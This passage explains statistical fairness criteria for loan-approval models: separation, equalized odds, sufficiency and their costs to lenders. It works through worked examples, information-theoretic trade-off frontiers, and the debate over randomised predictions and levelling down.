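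The other columns give the same percentages for the 2,400 applicants in groups a and b when the lender knows only their credit history and group. In the third column a bad loan costs as much as a good one earns, and in the last it costs three times as much.

| Requirement | Credit scores | Credit histories, equal costs | Credit histories, triple cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
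| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 60% | 60% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 52% | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 40% | 40% |

In the credit-score study, using a single threshold for all groups costs the lender almost none of its profit, while separation costs a fifth and parity nearly a third. Separation costs this much because the scores predict default less accurately for minority groups than for White borrowers, and the lender must lower its accuracy for every group to match the group whose defaults are hardest to predict.

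This order does not always hold. In the last column, the lender earns more under parity than under equalized odds. Any lending that satisfies equalized odds there loses money because the lender has to approve too many defaulters in group b, so its best policy under equalized odds is to lend to nobody.

The study's percentages also depend on its assumptions. The label was default on any account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan. *Classification* adds that an analysis of published scores can change only the thresholds. A lender that could retrain the score to achieve separation might lose less.

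### Predicting amounts

If the label is a number, such as the amount repaid, a model may need randomness to satisfy separation. Tang and Zhang start with a linear case in which a feature X equals a multiple of the attribute A plus noise, and the label Y equals a multiple of X plus more noise, possibly with a further effect of A through a hidden variable. They assume that X affects Y, that A and Y are dependent, and that both noise terms have smooth densities that are positive everywhere. Then a linear combination of A and X that gives X any weight can satisfy separation only if both noise terms are normal.

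A simple version is X = A + e₁ and Y = X + e₂, where both noise terms are normal with variance 1. Among people with attribute A who repaid Y, X is then normal with mean (A + Y)/2 and variance 1/2. The prediction X − A/2 is therefore normal with mean Y/2 and variance 1/2, whatever the value of A, so separation holds. The attribute can have any distribution.

If the noise terms share some other distribution, the average of X given A and Y is still (A + Y)/2 by symmetry. Within each label stratum, the prediction X − A/2 then has the same average for every value of A, but its spread changes with the distance between Y and A. If the two noise distributions differ, it may be impossible to equalise even the averages this way.

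Tang and Zhang give an exact condition for separation that applies to predictors of any form. Among people with a given label, the features that lead to a given prediction must have the same total probability at every value of the attribute. This restates the definition of separation in terms of the features, so it does not help a lender find such a predictor. They argue that an accurate deterministic model will rarely meet the condition. But a deterministic rule can come close to imitating a coin toss by using the later decimal places of a continuous feature, so the obstacle is smaller than the result for linear models suggests.

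### What randomisation can and cannot do

With a binary label and a few groups, randomising the predictions is enough to achieve separation while keeping them informative. If the predictions are informative in every group, each group's ROC curve lies above the diagonal (after reversing predictions where necessary), so some point above the diagonal lies under all the curves, and every group can reach it by randomising.

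For continuous labels, Tang and Zhang state that a "non-trivial" randomised predictor satisfying separation always exists. "Non-trivial" here means only that the prediction depends on the features or the attribute, so a prediction based on the last digit of an account number would qualify, even though it reveals nothing about repayment. Their proof also has a gap, because its last step rescales the predictor's probabilities in a way that can undo separation.

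The paper suggests that the result extends to labels with several classes, but there are counterexamples when the features take few values. Suppose borrowers default, repay late or repay on time. In group a, 20%, 50% and 80% of these borrowers respectively have strong credit histories. In group b, the shares are 20%, 30% and 80%. The lender can choose any chance of approval for strong and for weak histories in each group. To equalize approval rates across groups among defaulters and among those who repay on time, it must use the same two chances in both groups. The rates among late payers then differ between groups unless strong and weak histories have the same chance, so separation is possible only with a useless predictor that gives every borrower the same chance of approval.

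Tang and Zhang gave neural networks random noise as an extra input. On simulated data with non-normal noise, deterministic networks almost always failed a test of separation, while randomised ones often passed. The randomised networks passed less often when the test sample was large compared with the 200 training cases. On crime data from American communities, noise did not clearly help a linear model, because independent noise weakens a dependence on the attribute without removing it.

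Tang and Zhang also worry about using random decisions when the stakes are high. Two identical applicants can get different answers, and people may use the predictions in ways that remove the randomness. In the credit-history example, an applicant in group b with a weak history has a 16% chance of a loan. If the lender made a new random draw for each application, applying five times would give the applicant a 58% chance of at least one approval.

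### The separation-utility frontier

Error rates describe yes-or-no decisions. For predictions of any type, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* measures utility by I(Ŷ; Y), the information that the prediction carries about the label, and violation by the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ; A | Y). The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Ŷ; Y) + I(Ŷ; A | Y) = I(Ŷ; (Y, A)).

All the information in the prediction about the label and the attribute together therefore counts as either utility or violation. The total differs between predictors, so this split does not in itself create a trade-off. Using natural logarithms, S has a utility of 0.191 and a violation of 0, while C has a utility of 0.188 and a violation of 0.089, so S is better on both.

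The frontier is the highest utility available at each level of violation. For deterministic predictors it can have any non-decreasing shape. The paper shows that it becomes concave if the lender may choose between predictors at random and reveals which one it used. Let N be the random choice, made independently of the applicant. Since N alone carries no information about the label or the attribute,

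I((N, Ŷ); Y) = average over N of I(Ŷ; Y) for the chosen predictor,

and the same holds for the violation. Tossing a coin between C and a rule that approves nobody therefore halves both numbers, to 0.094 and 0.045. Mixing two predictors reaches any point on the line between them, which fills in every dip in the frontier. Each further reduction in violation then costs at least as much utility as the previous one of the same size.

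Revealing the random choice also makes separation harder to satisfy. The violation is then an average of the individual predictors' violations, which are never negative, so it is zero only if almost every predictor in the mixture satisfies separation by itself. The adjusted version of C satisfies equalized odds only while the draws stay secret, because someone who knows each applicant's draw can see that the lender always uses a rule that treats the groups differently.

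The frontier was very steep near zero violation on Bank, but on Adult and COMPAS utility fell gradually. Because the frontier is concave, a line through two predictors on it, extended towards zero violation, never falls below it. A developer who has two such predictors can use the line to get a quick lower bound on the utility lost by reducing the violation further.

### When the trade-off is unavoidable

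The paper proves that a trade-off between separation and utility is unavoidable if the features X, which exclude the attribute A, are independent of A given Y, and every label can occur with every value of A. The highest utility compatible with separation is then the highest that a predictor can achieve from X alone.

For a fixed value a₀ of the attribute A, the predictor f(X, a₀) treats everyone as if they had that value. Among people with the same label, X has the same distribution at every value of A. So if f(X, A) satisfies separation, it has the same distribution as f(X, a₀) for each label. The two predictors are therefore equally informative about the label, and f(X, a₀) does not use the attribute.

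Suppose the only feature is a rating that is favourable for 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Predictor S uses only this rating and has a utility of 0.191 and no violation. A lender that also knows the group can score each applicant by their exact repayment probability. For favourable and unfavourable ratings respectively, this is 86% and 27% in group a, and 63% and 10% in group b. Utility rises to 0.221, but the score reveals the group completely and the violation is 0.65.

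The first condition requires that, among people with the same label, the features carry no information about the attribute, even in combination. Addresses, browsing histories and most other real features violate it. So do the credit histories behind predictor C, which are strong for 89% of repayers in group a and 44% in group b. Where the condition holds, a lender can satisfy separation just by leaving the attribute out of the model.

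The paper acknowledges that raw data may not meet the condition and suggests transforming the features first. The transformation may itself discard information about the label, and the theorem does not account for that loss. On the Adult dataset, a network without access to the attribute came close to zero violation, and networks with higher utility all had some violation, as the theorem predicts. It remains an open question when trade-offs are unavoidable for arbitrary data.

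### Approximate separation with approximate sufficiency

Exact separation and exact sufficiency usually conflict, but a model can come close to both. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett measure the violation of separation by I(A; R | Y) and the violation of sufficiency by I(A; Y | R), the information that the attribute adds about the label once the prediction is known. They ask which combinations of the two a predictor can reach from given features. Most of their results hold for a family of measures that also includes chi-squared divergence.

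The set of reachable combinations is convex, by the same kind of averaging argument as before. One point in the set comes from a constant prediction, which satisfies separation and violates sufficiency by I(A; Y). Another comes from a prediction that outputs all the features, which satisfies sufficiency if the attribute adds nothing about the label once the features are known. The lowest reachable violation of sufficiency then falls along a convex curve as the permitted violation of separation grows. A developer can choose any point on the curve instead of giving up one criterion entirely.

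The table gives both violations, along with utility, for the rules discussed so far.

| | Utility | Violation of separation | Violation of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.191 | 0 | 0.030 |
| P | 0.152 | 0.022 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.188 | 0.089 | 0 |
| C, adjusted for equalized odds | 0.061 | 0 | 0.041 |
| Approve nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.046 |

Approving nobody violates both criteria less than predictor P does, so low violations of both are not evidence of a good model. Benger and Ligett therefore include the prediction's information about the label as a third coordinate. They prove that the maximum information a predictor can have about the label is a concave, non-decreasing function of the violation of separation.

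Sufficiency, unlike separation, may be completely out of reach. Splitting the information that the attribute shares with the prediction and label in two ways gives

violation of sufficiency = violation of separation + I(A; Y) − I(A; R).

The prediction cannot contain more information about the attribute than the features do, so I(A; R) is at most I(A; X). If I(A; X) is smaller than I(A; Y), every predictor violates sufficiency by at least the difference. In one of Benger and Ligett's simulations these values were 0.035 and 0.044, so the violation was at least 0.009. Removing the attribute from the data can make I(A; X) smaller than I(A; Y).

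Predictor S's decisions carry 0.016 of information about the group, less than the label's 0.046. By the same formula, nobody who receives only these decisions can turn them into a prediction that satisfies sufficiency. Further processing never increases the violation of separation, but it may discard information about the label.

### Making the better-served group worse off

Critics object that separation can require a lender to treat one group worse without helping anyone, which philosophers call levelling down. When the lender adjusts predictor C for equalized odds, 256 fewer repayers in group a get loans and only 32 more in group b do. Group b also gets 128 more loans that end in default, which can harm the borrowers as well as the lender. Equal opportunity is an even clearer example, because the lender satisfies it most profitably by leaving group b's loans unchanged and refusing half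 of the applicants with strong histories in group a.

In the credit-score study, Hardt and colleagues found that people who would not default had a slightly harder time getting loans under equalized odds than under equal opportunity, whatever their group, because equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates.

They reply that separation shifts the burden of poor prediction from the people a model misjudges to the organisation that uses it, which can pay for better data. For example, if a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, predictors C and S for groups a and b each earn the profit of 600 good loans. A lender with no fairness requirement therefore has no reason to switch from credit histories to the information that S uses. Under equalized odds, a lender using credit histories earns at most 312, while one using S still earns 600, so the better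 information is worth at least 288 good loans.

The incentive to predict well is strongest for small groups. Without a fairness requirement, a lender loses little by predicting badly for a group that makes up 2% of its applicants. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for that group limit the decisions the lender can make about everyone else.

This is a good reply when better information exists and the lender bears the cost of its mistakes. But the lender may find it cheaper to stop lending, as in the example where a bad loan costs three times what a good one earns. A court that jails more harmless defendants to equalise its error rates bears little of the harm itself, so it has less reason to improve its data.

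Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting a model only when investing in better features and data is no longer an option. Pressure to collect better data cannot help then, and the people the adjustment makes worse off still have reason to complain.
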